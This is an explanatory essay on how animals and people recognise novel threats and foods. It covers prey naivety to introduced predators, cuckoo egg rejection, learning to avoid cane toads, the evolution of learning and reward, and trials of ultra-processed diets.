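Australia provides a natural test of whether prey recognize a new predator more readily when it resembles one they know. Dogs, foxes and cats arrived there with Europeans, but native mammals had already lived with another dog, the dingo, for about 4,000 years. In *Naiveté is not forever*, Carthey and Banks (2015) exposed native bush rats to the body odor of dogs, foxes, cats and a native predator, the spotted-tailed quoll. They filmed the rats and measured how much food they left behind, since nervous animals stop feeding sooner. The rats responded strongly to dog odor, leaving more food and spending more time watching for danger. Their responses to fox and cat odor were mixed.

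This is what we would expect if dingoes had prepared the rats for dogs. But dogs differ from foxes and cats in other ways, including how dangerous they are to a rat, and comparing the three introduced species cannot separate those differences from dogs' resemblance to dingoes. Comparing island and mainland bandicoots is a better test. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that island bandicoots were naive to dogs while mainland ones were not.

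The evidence from lizards is contradictory. The same paper describes Pacific island skinks that respond to the smell of Pacific rats, which they have known for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* reports that skinks did avoid ship rats on another island where Pacific rats are long established. If resemblance to a familiar rat matters, both groups should have avoided ship rats.

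Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also seem to disagree. Both measure responses as differences from undisturbed animals in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* (Hollander and Bourdeau, 2016) pooled 274 results on marine snails and bivalves, many of which change their growth or their shells when they detect a predator. The average response was 1.01 to native predators and 0.25 to introduced ones, and the confidence intervals were far apart. Analyzed separately, snails showed no clear response to introduced predators. The green crab was the predator in 81 percent of the experiments with introduced predators, so the result may partly reflect that species in particular.

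Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, pooled 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammals and found that the response to a predator's scent was the same, 0.6, whether the predator was native or introduced. The response also did not depend on how closely an introduced predator resembled a native one, or on how many generations the prey had lived with it. Larger prey were warier, perhaps because the predators in these studies hunt them more. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* reports a similar result from deserts in Australia, Israel and North America, where small mammals became equally vigilant at the smell of fox whatever their history with foxes.

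The choice of populations explains much of the disagreement. Wallach and colleagues deliberately included only wild animals that were already living alongside the predator, so their sample omitted any population that a newcomer had wiped out. Australia has lost many such populations. More than two thirds of the world's recent mammal extinctions happened there, and foxes and cats are among the suspected causes of most of them (Harrison 2025, *Keeping our havened populations fighting fit*). Wallach and colleagues accept that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions, and they consider short-term naivety toward unfamiliar predators well supported. Their result therefore shows that survivors become wary, but it is weak evidence of how prey behave at first contact.

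The extinction of a prey species does not show that it failed to recognize its predators. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* attributes the decline of native prey mainly to their poor defenses against introduced predators and to the high densities those predators often reach. At high predator densities, even animals that recognize the predator may be killed because they encounter it so often.

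### Prey from varied predator communities

The *multipredator hypothesis* is that a population that loses one of its predators will often keep its defense against that predator, provided other predators remain. Blumstein (2009) describes the underlying assumption that defenses against different predators do not evolve independently. For example, vigilance that protects a wallaby from eagles may also protect it from dingoes, so eagles alone can preserve that vigilance. Many biologists extend the idea to predators that the prey has never met.

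According to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, kangaroo and wallaby species that lost all their predators soon lost their defensive behavior, while losing one or two predators made little difference. The same paper cites California ground squirrels that still recognized rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years without them. Some isolated populations have lost their ability to recognize predators in 130 years.

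Some of this spread may arise because some defenses burden the animal more than others. General vigilance takes time from feeding every day, so selection removes it once it stops saving lives. The ability to recognize a rattlesnake is almost no burden where there are no rattlesnakes, because nothing triggers the response. Like the water insects' response to extreme polarization, it is then not exposed to selection.

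Harrison describes an experiment on the extended version of the hypothesis. Conservationists protect threatened Australian mammals in fenced reserves and on islands free of foxes and cats, but animals that live there without any predators tend to lose their defenses. One reserve held woylies, small relatives of kangaroos, together with chuditch, a small native marsupial predator. After eight years with the chuditch, the woylies struggled as much as wild ones when handled, and their hind feet, which help them leap away, were as long. Researchers then released woylies from the reserve and from the wild into bushland with foxes, cats and chuditch. Ten months later, they found no difference in survival between the two groups.

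So experience with one small predator, the chuditch, may have prepared the woylies for two larger ones they had never met. The release did not include woylies from a reserve without predators, so it does not show how much the chuditch helped. The woylies also had eight years for both selection and learning, so the release cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Cuckoos and the birds that raise them

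Unlike the foxes that hunt woylies, cuckoos evolve to deceive particular birds. A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick pushes the host's own eggs and chicks out. A host that removes the foreign egg in time saves its brood. The eggs that hosts fail to notice hatch, so over generations cuckoo eggs come to look like the hosts' own. This puts pressure on the proxy hosts use, an egg's appearance, without any cuckoo having to intend it.

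Biologists study the hosts' rule by placing painted or model eggs in nests and checking later whether the hosts have removed them. A host may keep a foreign egg because it cannot tell the egg from its own, which Turner and colleagues call poor discrimination, or because it can tell but has too little reason to act, which they call bias.

A made-up example shows why a host might tolerate an odd egg. Suppose a cuckoo has visited 10 percent of nests, removing a cuckoo egg saves three young, and mistakenly removing one of the host's own eggs loses one. The right side of the threshold formula is then (0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 3) = 3. The host should reject the oddest egg in its nest only if an egg that odd is at least three times as likely in a nest with a cuckoo egg as in one without. If cuckoos have visited only 1 percent of nests, an egg that odd must be at least 33 times as likely.

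Better mimicry makes rejection less worthwhile. Suppose cuckoo eggs differ from the host's own by two standard deviations in color. At the best threshold, the host rejects 67 percent of cuckoo eggs and mistakenly removes an egg from 6 percent of clean nests. If mimicry narrows the difference to half a standard deviation, the best threshold rises, and the host rejects less than 3 percent of cuckoo eggs. It loses many more broods, but no other threshold on egg color would leave it with more surviving young. By the definition in the first section, the host is severely harmed but not in a trap, unless it could use some other cue.

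### Why hosts feed the cuckoo chick

Many birds that reject foreign eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick, even though it looks nothing like their own chicks and may outgrow the adults. This is partly because rejecting a chick benefits the host less than rejecting an egg. By the time the host is feeding the cuckoo, its own eggs or chicks are already gone, so deserting saves only the time and effort of raising the cuckoo.

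In the 1990s, the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that hosts also accept cuckoo chicks because learning to recognize their own chicks could backfire. A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch will usually see some of its own, even if one belongs to a cuckoo. But if it learned what its chicks look like from a first brood with a cuckoo in it, it would see only the cuckoo and would reject its own young in later broods.

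Suppose again that 10 percent of nests contain a cuckoo. A normal brood yields three young, and deserting a cuckoo chick leaves time for a replacement brood that yields one. Hosts that accept every chick average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 young a season. Hosts that learned from a normal first brood average 2.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 in later seasons. But the 10 percent of hosts that learned from a cuckoo raise none of their own, so learners as a whole average 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, and accepting every chick is the better rule.

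The argument depends on hosts learning from their first brood, and it does not imply that hosts will always accept a cuckoo chick. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia, for example, desert some nests where one has hatched.

### One cue or several

Autzen summarizes Sterelny's distinction between two ways of recognizing things. A *detection system* links one cue to one response. Cockroaches, for example, run from the gust of air that a toad's head makes as it strikes. A *robust tracking system* uses several cues. Reed warblers deciding whether to reject an egg take account of its size, when it appeared and whether they have seen a cuckoo nearby.

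Sterelny claims that how well a detection system works depends on the environment. Detection systems do well in *transparent* environments, where a simple cue reliably goes with the thing that matters, and badly in *translucent* ones, where different things look alike or things of the same kind look different. Polarized light was a reliable cue to water for insects until people built roads, which also polarize light. Cuckoos make nests translucent to their hosts by laying eggs that look like the hosts' own, and selection on the cuckoos maintains the resemblance.

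In the egg example with cuckoo eggs two standard deviations away, suppose that a second cue, the sight of a cuckoo, raises the probability of a foreign egg from 10 to 25 percent. The right side of the formula falls from 3 to 1, so the host should now reject 84 percent of cuckoo eggs instead of 67 percent. Mistakes also rise, from 6 to 16 percent of clean nests. Seeing a cuckoo helps even when the egg is a perfect copy, because mimicry of the egg does not hide the adult.

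Cockroaches and reed warblers fit Sterelny's claim, but two hand-picked cases do not test it. The jewel beetles in the previous section used at least three cues and still mounted bottles. Relying on several cues protects an animal only if something that matches one cue is unlikely to match the others.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tricks

Some hosts reject cuckoo eggs but accept cuckoo chicks, which is evidence that exposure to deception does not make recognition robust in general. Their ancestors faced cuckoos at both stages, yet the skill they evolved for eggs does not extend to chicks. If Lotem is right, more exposure to cuckoos would not necessarily change this, because hosts have no safe way to learn what their own chicks look like.

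Living with chuditch may have protected woylies from foxes and cats, but a woylie can escape a fox without knowing what a fox is, if it is quick to run from anything that approaches. The woylies are therefore not necessarily evidence for the opposite view. *Predator-prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* treats this difference between general and specific cues as one of the main reasons why some naive prey cope with new predators and others do not. A general cue covers dangers that the animal has never met, but it also causes more false alarms, which can do a lot of harm, as in the case of Trimmer and colleagues' tourists.

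A host can get broad protection more easily by knowing its own eggs well. It can then reject any egg that looks different, including that of a parasite new to the area, whereas a host that recognized only the usual cuckoo egg would accept the new one. A close enough copy can still fool a host that knows its own eggs, and selection on cuckoos tends to produce such copies.

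## When learning corrects an inherited preference

A harmful inherited preference does less damage to an animal that can learn from its mistakes. Almost all animals can learn, yet many keep making the same mistakes. In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor and colleagues (2019) explain why by dividing learning into steps. The animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, survive, perceive the outcome and connect the outcome with its response. If any step fails, the inherited preference doesn't change.

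### Traps that teach nothing

In cloudy water, fathead minnows cannot see unfamiliar predators well enough to learn to respond to them. Other animals perceive a cue but respond in a way that prevents them from learning about it. For instance, an animal that always hides from tourists never finds out that they are harmless.

Even a fast learner may die before it can use what it learns if its mistakes are dangerous. If an animal survives each mistake with probability s and needs n mistakes to learn, its chance of living to use the lesson is sⁿ. That chance is 59 percent for an animal that needs five mistakes and has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, but only 10 percent for an animal that needs a single mistake and has a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

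Some animals make the choice only once, so they cannot learn from the outcome. A mayfly that lays all her eggs on a road, for example, has none left for a stream. Other animals choose repeatedly but don't see the outcome. Many frogs leave a pond after laying, so they never see their tadpoles die if it dries up early. An approaching train may hit an animal too soon after the cue for the animal to respond or learn.

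An animal that sees a bad outcome may still attribute it to chance. Psychologists have found that animals persist longer with an option that used to reward them irregularly than with one that rewarded them every time, which is called the *partial reinforcement effect*. Suppose a ruined food patch never yields anything, and an animal starts out 99 percent sure that its patch is as good as ever. If the patch used to yield food on 95 percent of visits, two empty visits in a row make it more likely than not that the patch is ruined, but it takes seven if the patch used to yield food on half of visits.

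### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

Seabirds that follow fishing boats do learn, but learning leaves them worse off. Crews throw unwanted fish overboard, and gannets learn that they can find food near boats with little flying. But the discarded fish are poor food and unsuitable for chicks. Greggor and colleagues think the birds are unlikely to stop, because they would have to learn to avoid something that keeps rewarding them.

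Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gannet gets ten units of food a day by eating discards behind fishing boats and eight by hunting, but raises 0.2 chicks a year on discards and 0.6 on its own catch. A gannet that divided its time evenly would raise about 0.4. One that learned to get as much food as possible would always follow boats and raise 0.2. Learning would therefore double the loss L, from 0.2 to 0.4 chicks a year.

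The red-necked grebes described in the first section learn from a whole breeding season on a pond, a signal closer to reproductive success. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, followed marked grebes on Polish fish ponds from 1996 to 2014. Grebes moved the next year in 33 of 40 cases after nesting on a pond whose fish were too large for chicks, but in only 12 of 53 cases after nesting on a good pond. Of those 33 moves, 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before. Many birds had inspected their new pond the year before they moved.

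This strategy would be sensible if ponds stayed the same, but fish farmers often change the stock between years. Birds that moved to a good pond, or stayed on one, could find it full of large fish the following spring. Birds that moved did not detectably improve their breeding success compared with those that stayed.

If a fraction c of ponds changes quality between years, a pond that was good last year is good this year with probability of about 1 − c. About half the ponds are good in any year, so a grebe choosing at random is right half the time. Learning helps when c is below one half and does harm when it is above. In Kloskowski's study, c ranged from 0.2 to 1 across sites and years.

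### Teaching quolls to avoid cane toads

People brought the cane toad to Australia in 1935 to control pests, and it has since spread across the tropical north. The northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial predator, eats frogs and also attacks toads. It mistakes the toad for food because the toad has the same cues as its prey, but the toad carries a poison very different from anything in native frogs. One adult toad can kill a quoll, so most quolls that attack one die before they can learn to avoid toads.

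Many animals avoid a food after it has made them sick once, a response called *conditioned taste aversion*. Very small toads are not lethal, so they can be used to teach quolls this aversion safely. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) fed each of 31 young captive quolls a dead toad that weighed less than two grams and was laced with a drug that causes nausea. They then released these quolls, along with 31 untrained ones, where toads were common.

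Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males, some within hours. Trained males had an estimated 88 percent chance of surviving each day, compared with 58 percent for untrained males. At those rates, 68 percent of trained males and 20 percent of untrained ones would remain after three days. The daily estimates for females were 94 percent with training and 84 percent without. All four daily estimates are probably too low, because they count quolls that left the area as dead.

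Females did better partly because they are more cautious. Males tend to bite large frogs without sniffing them first, and they often bite a toad on its poison glands. A female's caution may let her survive an encounter that would otherwise kill her, and learn from it. Two trained males still died after attacking large toads. They had learned from a tiny dead toad, and the size, sound and movement of a large live one may have outweighed what they had learned.

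The aversion may also attach to the wrong cue. *Origins of Knowledge* describes how rats easily connect a taste with sickness, and sights and sounds with electric shock. *Taste overshadows less salient cues to elicit food aversion in endangered marsupial* examines a resulting problem in quolls. Managers want quolls to avoid toads by sight or smell, but a strong taste can keep a quoll from learning to use those cues, and a quoll that recognizes toads only by taste has to bite one first.

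### What happened in the field

Early results in Kakadu National Park were encouraging. In *Avoiding the last supper*, Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017) used genetic tests to identify the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls and found that trained females had children and grandchildren that survived among toads. But *High mortality and small population size prevent population recovery* (2017), also led by Cremona, reports that a Kakadu population grew after conservationists added trained quolls, then crashed in March 2012. Dingoes or other dogs were the main cause of death among the radio-tracked quolls.

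*Out of the frying pan* (Jolly, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) describes the release in Kakadu of 22 quolls trained to avoid toads and seven untrained ones. Toads killed almost all the untrained quolls within three days. The trained quolls lived longer, and some mated, but dingoes killed many of them. The quolls came from an island without predators, and a short course of predator training had helped them little. Island Conservation (2026) describes a study in which quolls no longer avoided the scent of predators after 13 generations without them.

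According to Kakadu National Park's *Expansion of the ‘Toad Smart’ Quolls Project*, only three of the 22 trained quolls were known to be alive at the site after three weeks. The park released nine more trained quolls in 2017. Two survived, and toads apparently killed five. The park then stopped the releases until the method could be improved.

Conservationists had also hoped to train wild quolls to avoid toads by scattering baits before the toads arrived. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) reports on three baited populations in Western Australia and four unbaited ones. After the toads arrived, quoll numbers fell by 65 percent at the unbaited sites and by 94 percent at the baited sites.

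The baits may not have caused the larger decline, because the researchers had not assigned sites to the two groups at random. The dose may also have been too low. But most quolls in their trials lost the aversion within 120 days, and a wild quoll may not meet its first toad until long after it eats a bait. Indigo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies mistook an inborn reluctance to eat toads for a lasting effect of training. The grandchildren in Kakadu may also have survived because of an inborn reluctance, since nobody had trained them.

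The same approach looks more promising for crocodiles. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) removed the poisonous parts from toad carcasses, added a nausea-inducing salt, and hung the carcasses over pools in Western Australia. Wild freshwater crocodiles took 92 percent of these baits on the first day and 51 percent on the fifth. At one site on the fifth day, they took 76 percent of chicken baits but only 26 percent of toad baits, so fullness alone does not explain why they took fewer toads.

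In one gorge, toads killed about 30 percent of the crocodiles in 2020. Only three crocodiles died there after the baiting in 2021, and 11 percent of the population died in 2022. At a nearby site without baits, 36 percent died in 2022, but that site was the only control and had just 22 crocodiles. Rangers had also found only nine dead crocodiles in the gorge in 2021 before the baiting ended, compared with 63 in all of 2020, so deaths may already have been falling. Crocodiles in another gorge took many baits again at the start of the second year, which suggests that some had lost their aversion.

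Some predators become wary of toads without training. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that monitor lizards stop eating toads soon after toads arrive and still refuse them 80 years later. About 40 percent of lizards from areas without toads also refused a toad leg, though they readily ate other food. Existing caution and the deaths of less cautious lizards may therefore have added to the effect of learning.

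Quolls may be changing too. Australian Wildlife Conservancy found that quoll numbers in one part of the Kimberley fell by 73 percent after toads arrived, but quolls still lived at most survey sites in 2022–23. In October 2026, the organization released 18 quolls into a fenced reserve in Queensland that keeps out feral cats. Eco News' *Australia’s smallest quoll returns to north Queensland* (2026) also reports that the company Colossal is working on gene-edited quolls that can resist the toads' poison. These quolls would not need to learn to avoid toads, because eating one would no longer kill them.

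### When selection favors learning

Animals differ in how readily they learn, and in what they learn about. Biologists often say that changing environments favor learning, but this depends on what changes. Suppose an animal has two possible actions, and the same one is best in a fraction p of generations, where p is at least one half. Suppose also that individual experience points to the best action with probability q. An animal that always takes the usual best action is right with probability p, while one that follows its experience is right with probability q. Learning is better if

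q > p.

An inherited preference is right with probability p and a learner with probability q, so if p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the inherited preference is right more often. The same comparison applies to the grebes, where p is about one half and q is 1 − c.

In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), Dunlap and Stephens tested when selection favors learning by breeding fruit flies for 30 generations. In each generation, the flies encountered two egg-laying media, one containing bitter quinine, and later chose between the same media without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the medium they had designated as the right one. They varied how often the same medium was right and how reliably quinine had marked the wrong one. Learning improved when quinine was a reliable cue and the right medium kept changing. Selection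 worked against learning when the right medium was predictable and the cue was unreliable.

In a second experiment (2014), described in *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens varied which cue was reliable. They paired an unpleasant taste with either a color or an odor over dozens of generations of flies. In populations where odor was reliable and color was not, the flies became better at learning about odor and worse at learning about color. An animal that generally learns well may therefore still be slow to learn about a new danger if the cue that marks it was uninformative in its ancestors' environment.

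The experiments are unusually direct evidence because the researchers controlled the flies' evolutionary history, which biologists usually have to guess. However, they can no longer run tests on the evolved populations because the laboratory lost them during the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*.

Reliable cues also help within a single lifetime. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, female seed beetles searched for seeds that other beetles had not infested. Beetles with a reliable cue found these seeds sooner and improved faster between runs than beetles with an unreliable cue or none.

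### A preference that ten generations did not change

If learning fails to correct a preference, selection might still do so. Mortier and Bonte (*Trapped by habitat choice*, 2020) tried to change spider mites' preference between two plants through selective breeding. In each generation, they put 100 females from each of 12 populations on a strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, and recorded where the mites were a day later. They bred only from mites on tomato in four populations, only from mites on cucumber in another four, and alternated between the two in the last four. All the mites grew up on tomato.

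After ten generations, all three groups of mites still preferred cucumber, although they now reproduced better on tomato. At the start they had reproduced about equally well on both. The preference had become a trap because it led them to the worse plant, even though neither plant had changed. Mortier and Bonte think random genetic change had made the mites worse at living on cucumber, while constant exposure to tomato kept them adapted to it.

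Selection on the preference was about as strong as it could be, since no mite that made the wrong choice had offspring in the next generation. The preference most likely failed to evolve because the mites hardly differed in it genetically, which left selection little variation to act on. Preferences are not always this fixed. *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?* reports that fruit flies evolved an attraction to a yeast they had initially liked less in about six months.

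Mites raised on tomato chose tomato more often than mites raised on cucumber did, so their preference did respond to experience. Mortier and Bonte argue that this effect can gradually undo a trap. A few animals end up in the better habitat by accident, and their offspring grow up there and prefer it. Because these animals breed more successfully, their share of the population grows. The process doesn't require any animal to compare outcomes, but it does require enough accidental arrivals and enough time.

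### Simulations of inherited reward

Learning depends on something that makes one outcome feel or count as better than another, and animals largely inherit this too. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated creatures that had to find plants and avoid predators. Each creature had two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learning made it more likely to choose those that raised the rating. Offspring inherited the rating network and the action network's starting state, with mutations.

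The creatures never received outside information about which ratings were correct. Those with unhelpful ratings left fewer descendants. Populations that combined learning with evolution did better than populations with only one.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which inherited reward would be best for an agent that learns. If F(h) is the fitness an agent achieves over its life history h, the best reward function is

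R* = argmax E[F(h) | the agent learns from R],

where the maximum runs over the available reward functions R, and the average E covers the environments the agent might be born into. R* need not equal F, because an agent has limited time to learn.

In one simulated environment, an agent's fitness depended only on eating food, which appeared inside closed boxes. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life, so an agent rewarded only for eating had no reward to learn from during that time. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so the agent had mastered this by the time food appeared. Rewarding this proxy goal as well as eating led to higher fitness than rewarding eating alone.

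Now suppose the boxes never contain food again and the food lies in the open. Learning can change how the agent pursues its rewards but not which outcomes are rewarding. Opening boxes would stay rewarding, so the agent would get better at opening empty ones. It might still learn to eat the food outside if the reward for eating outweighed the reward for opening boxes.

Corrective feedback helps only if the signal the animal learns from still tracks the objective under the new conditions. Quolls can learn from nausea because the toads that cause it are also dangerous to eat, but gannets can learn the wrong lesson from food that still rewards the adults when it no longer meets their chicks' needs. A signal closer to reproductive success is not always more useful, since it tends to arrive late. A gannet learns whether it has found food on every dive, while a grebe needs a whole season to learn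 how its chicks fare, and the pond may hold different fish by the next spring.

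## Human appetite and processed food

Like gannets, people learn from what they eat, but people get feedback from several sources at once. Some signals take seconds to change how much a person eats, and others take months. Human appetite is therefore a set of linked controls, and no single control measures how much energy the body needs.

### Controls that work at different speeds

Taste and touch act before signals from the gut. In *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded cells in a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the gut. When the researchers put food straight into animals' stomachs, most of the cells grew steadily more active over many minutes as the total amount of food increased. When the animals ate the same food by mouth, this build-up disappeared, and most cells responded for seconds at a time as food touched the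 mouth.

Over a few meals, people also learn how much energy to expect from a food's flavor. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how they come to eat less of the foods whose flavors they associate with high energy and more of those they associate with low energy.

The slowest control responds to body fat, which releases a hormone called leptin. When a dieter loses fat, leptin falls, appetite increases and the body uses less energy, which is a major reason lost weight returns. The body also resists gains. People who deliberately overeat in experiments tend to lose the added weight afterward (*Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*).

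Researchers disagree about whether this control keeps body weight near one value or between two limits. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* describes a *set point*, a narrow range to which the body returns from either side. The biologist John Speakman instead proposes a lower and an upper limit, between which weight can drift. An animal below the lower limit risks starving, and one above the upper limit may be too slow to escape predators. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* explains that predators may have posed little threat to human ancestors for the past two million years, and that nobody knows how the body enforces the upper limit. If Speakman is right, selection mostly penalized errors in one direction, toward low weight, as it did with the water insects' response to polarized light.

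| Control | What it responds to | How soon it affects eating |
|---|---|---|
| Taste and touch | Food in the mouth | Seconds |
| Fullness | Food in the stomach and gut | Minutes |
| Learned flavor preference | After-effects of earlier meals | A few meals |
| Regulation of body fat | Leptin and other signals | Weeks to months |

Heart disease and diabetes usually take years to develop, too long for any of these controls to correct the eating that contributed to them.

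### Two trials of ultra-processed diets

*Ultra-processed food* is a category in the Nova classification, which sorts foods by processing rather than nutrients. The category covers industrial products made from food extracts and additives, including many breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced breads.

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults in a hospital ward for 28 days. Each person ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The meals and snacks supplied about twice the energy each person needed, and the researchers told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals on the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

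People ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Yet they rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and their hunger and fullness scores did not differ detectably when adjusted for how much they had eaten. The pleasantness ratings are evidence against the simplest account, that processed food is a supernormal stimulus people overeat because it tastes better than anything natural.

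The effect may weaken with time, since intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, though the gap between the diets was still 459 kcal in the second week of each. The gap also depended on the menu. Once a week, each person spent a day in a sealed chamber that measured energy use and ate a fixed set of meals not served on other days. On those days, people ate almost the same amount on both diets.

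Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in England, called UPDATE, and reported it in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. Their 55 participants were overweight or obese, lived at home and normally got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food. The researchers provided eight weeks of each diet, and both diets followed the British government's healthy eating guide. People lost 2.06 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one. The order of the diets affected the result. In a comparison of only the first diet each person ate, the gap was 1.86 percentage points.

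An ultra-processed diet can therefore lead to weight loss if it improves on what people ate before. The ultra-processed diet also lowered LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, more than the minimally processed diet did, but the minimally processed diet did more to lower triglycerides and reduce cravings. Taste may have mattered more than it did in Hall's ward. Participants rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavor, and ten of the 12 people who dropped out did so while eating it, while none did so on the ultra-processed diet.

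### Density, speed, protein or processing

The meals Hall and colleagues served matched in energy density only if drinks were counted. The researchers had dissolved fiber in the drinks because the ultra-processed food lacked it, but drinks do little to make people feel full. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute.

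*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested eating speed while holding processing almost constant. In the study, 41 Dutch adults ate two diets for two weeks each, both about 95 percent ultra-processed. One used foods whose texture makes people eat slowly, and the other used foods that people eat quickly. The diets matched in energy density and in how much people liked them. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet. Their weight did not differ between the diets, but they lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one.

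The slow diet also had less fat and more protein, although Forde and colleagues found that macronutrients did not account for the result. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports a separate 11-day trial in which people who ate less because of texture did not compensate by eating more later. Forde and colleagues also cite two shorter studies in which texture affected intake whether or not the food was ultra-processed.

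Protein could explain some of what Hall found. If people eat until they have had a fixed amount of protein P, and protein supplies a fraction f of the energy in their food, their total intake is

E = P / f.

The unprocessed diet, including snacks, offered 15.6 percent of its energy as protein, and the ultra-processed diet offered 14 percent. Someone who ate 2,500 kcal of the unprocessed diet would get 390 kcal of protein, and would need about 2,790 kcal of the ultra-processed diet to get the same amount. Hall and colleagues calculated that this effect could explain at most about half the difference in energy intake. Protein intake was nearly identical on the two diets, which fits this explanation. But people could have chosen the foods richest in protein and left the rest, and it is unclear why they did not.

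*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes Hall's data to see which parts of each meal people ate. All 20 participants ate more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, 57 percent more on average, while taking in less energy. They filled up on fruit and vegetables even though more energy-dense foods were on the plate. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, though the trial did not vary these nutrients separately.

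They also measured how evenly each meal combined carbohydrate and fat. Their index is 1 − |2x − 1|, where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two. It equals 1 for an even mixture and 0 for carbohydrate or fat alone. People ate more energy at meals with a more even mixture, and ultra-processed lunches and dinners scored higher on the index. Few wild foods are rich in both carbohydrate and fat, so the mixture may be a cue that manufacturers can push beyond its old range.

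Energy density and eating speed have the best support so far, and *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* argues that they matter more than processing itself. They would also explain why people felt no fuller after eating 500 kcal more. In wild foods, energy usually came with bulk and chewing. Milling, softening and drying remove much of both, so the eater's sense of how much they have eaten lags behind the energy they have taken in. This is a recognition failure in the control that ends a meal. However, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* found that people show some sensitivity to calories in energy-rich meals.

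### Herders who moved to the city

Feeding trials last only weeks, but metabolic disease takes years to develop. In *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020) studied 1,226 adults of Turkana ancestry in Kenya. Some still herded livestock and lived largely on milk, meat and blood. Others had given up herding but stayed in the same remote region, and others lived in towns in central Kenya. The researchers measured ten indicators, such as blood pressure, blood glucose and waist size, and counted how many exceeded clinical cutoffs. The share was 4 percent among herders, 7 percent among rural people who no longer herded, 13 percent in the towns and 39 percent in the United States.

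None of the ten indicators individually differed between the two rural groups, although the group that had given up herding ate more sugar, oil and starch. Lea and colleagues infer that a change in lifestyle must pass some threshold before it does much harm. They also note that hunter-gatherers are no healthier in these respects than herders or small farmers, whose ways of life are only about 12,000 years old. A diet can therefore differ greatly from a Stone Age diet without causing metabolic disease.

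Genetic differences between populations could not easily explain the gap between countryside and town, since everyone in the comparison had the same ancestry. Lea and colleagues also tested a rival kind of mismatch, in which a child's body prepares for the conditions around it and suffers if adult life turns out otherwise. In a simplified form, they fitted

disease risk = a + b × (urban birthplace) + c × (urban adulthood) + e × (both).

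If mismatch within a lifetime caused the harm, e would be clearly negative, because people born in towns would cope better with town life. The researchers found no sign of this. Being born in a crowded place raised risk wherever people lived later, so the effects of the two exposures added together.

Inactivity is another rival explanation for obesity. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared energy use, measured with labeled water, in 4,213 adults from 34 populations. People in richer countries burned more energy in total because they were bigger. After adjustment for body size, they burned slightly less, but this difference accounted for only about a tenth of their additional body fat. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to eating, though they inferred intake rather than measuring it directly. Exercise may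 still protect health in other ways. *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient* found that Orang Asli (the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia) who moved more had less diabetes and body fat, although illness can also make people move less.

Diet predicted health less well than one might expect. In the Turkana study, population density and type of work explained more of the difference between town and country than any food did. Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, also found that electricity, plumbing and household goods predicted health better than diet did in about 3,700 Turkana and 1,100 Orang Asli. This may be partly because diet is harder to measure. People remember their meals poorly, whereas a researcher can see whether a house has electricity, and houses with electricity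 have probably had access to shops for longer.

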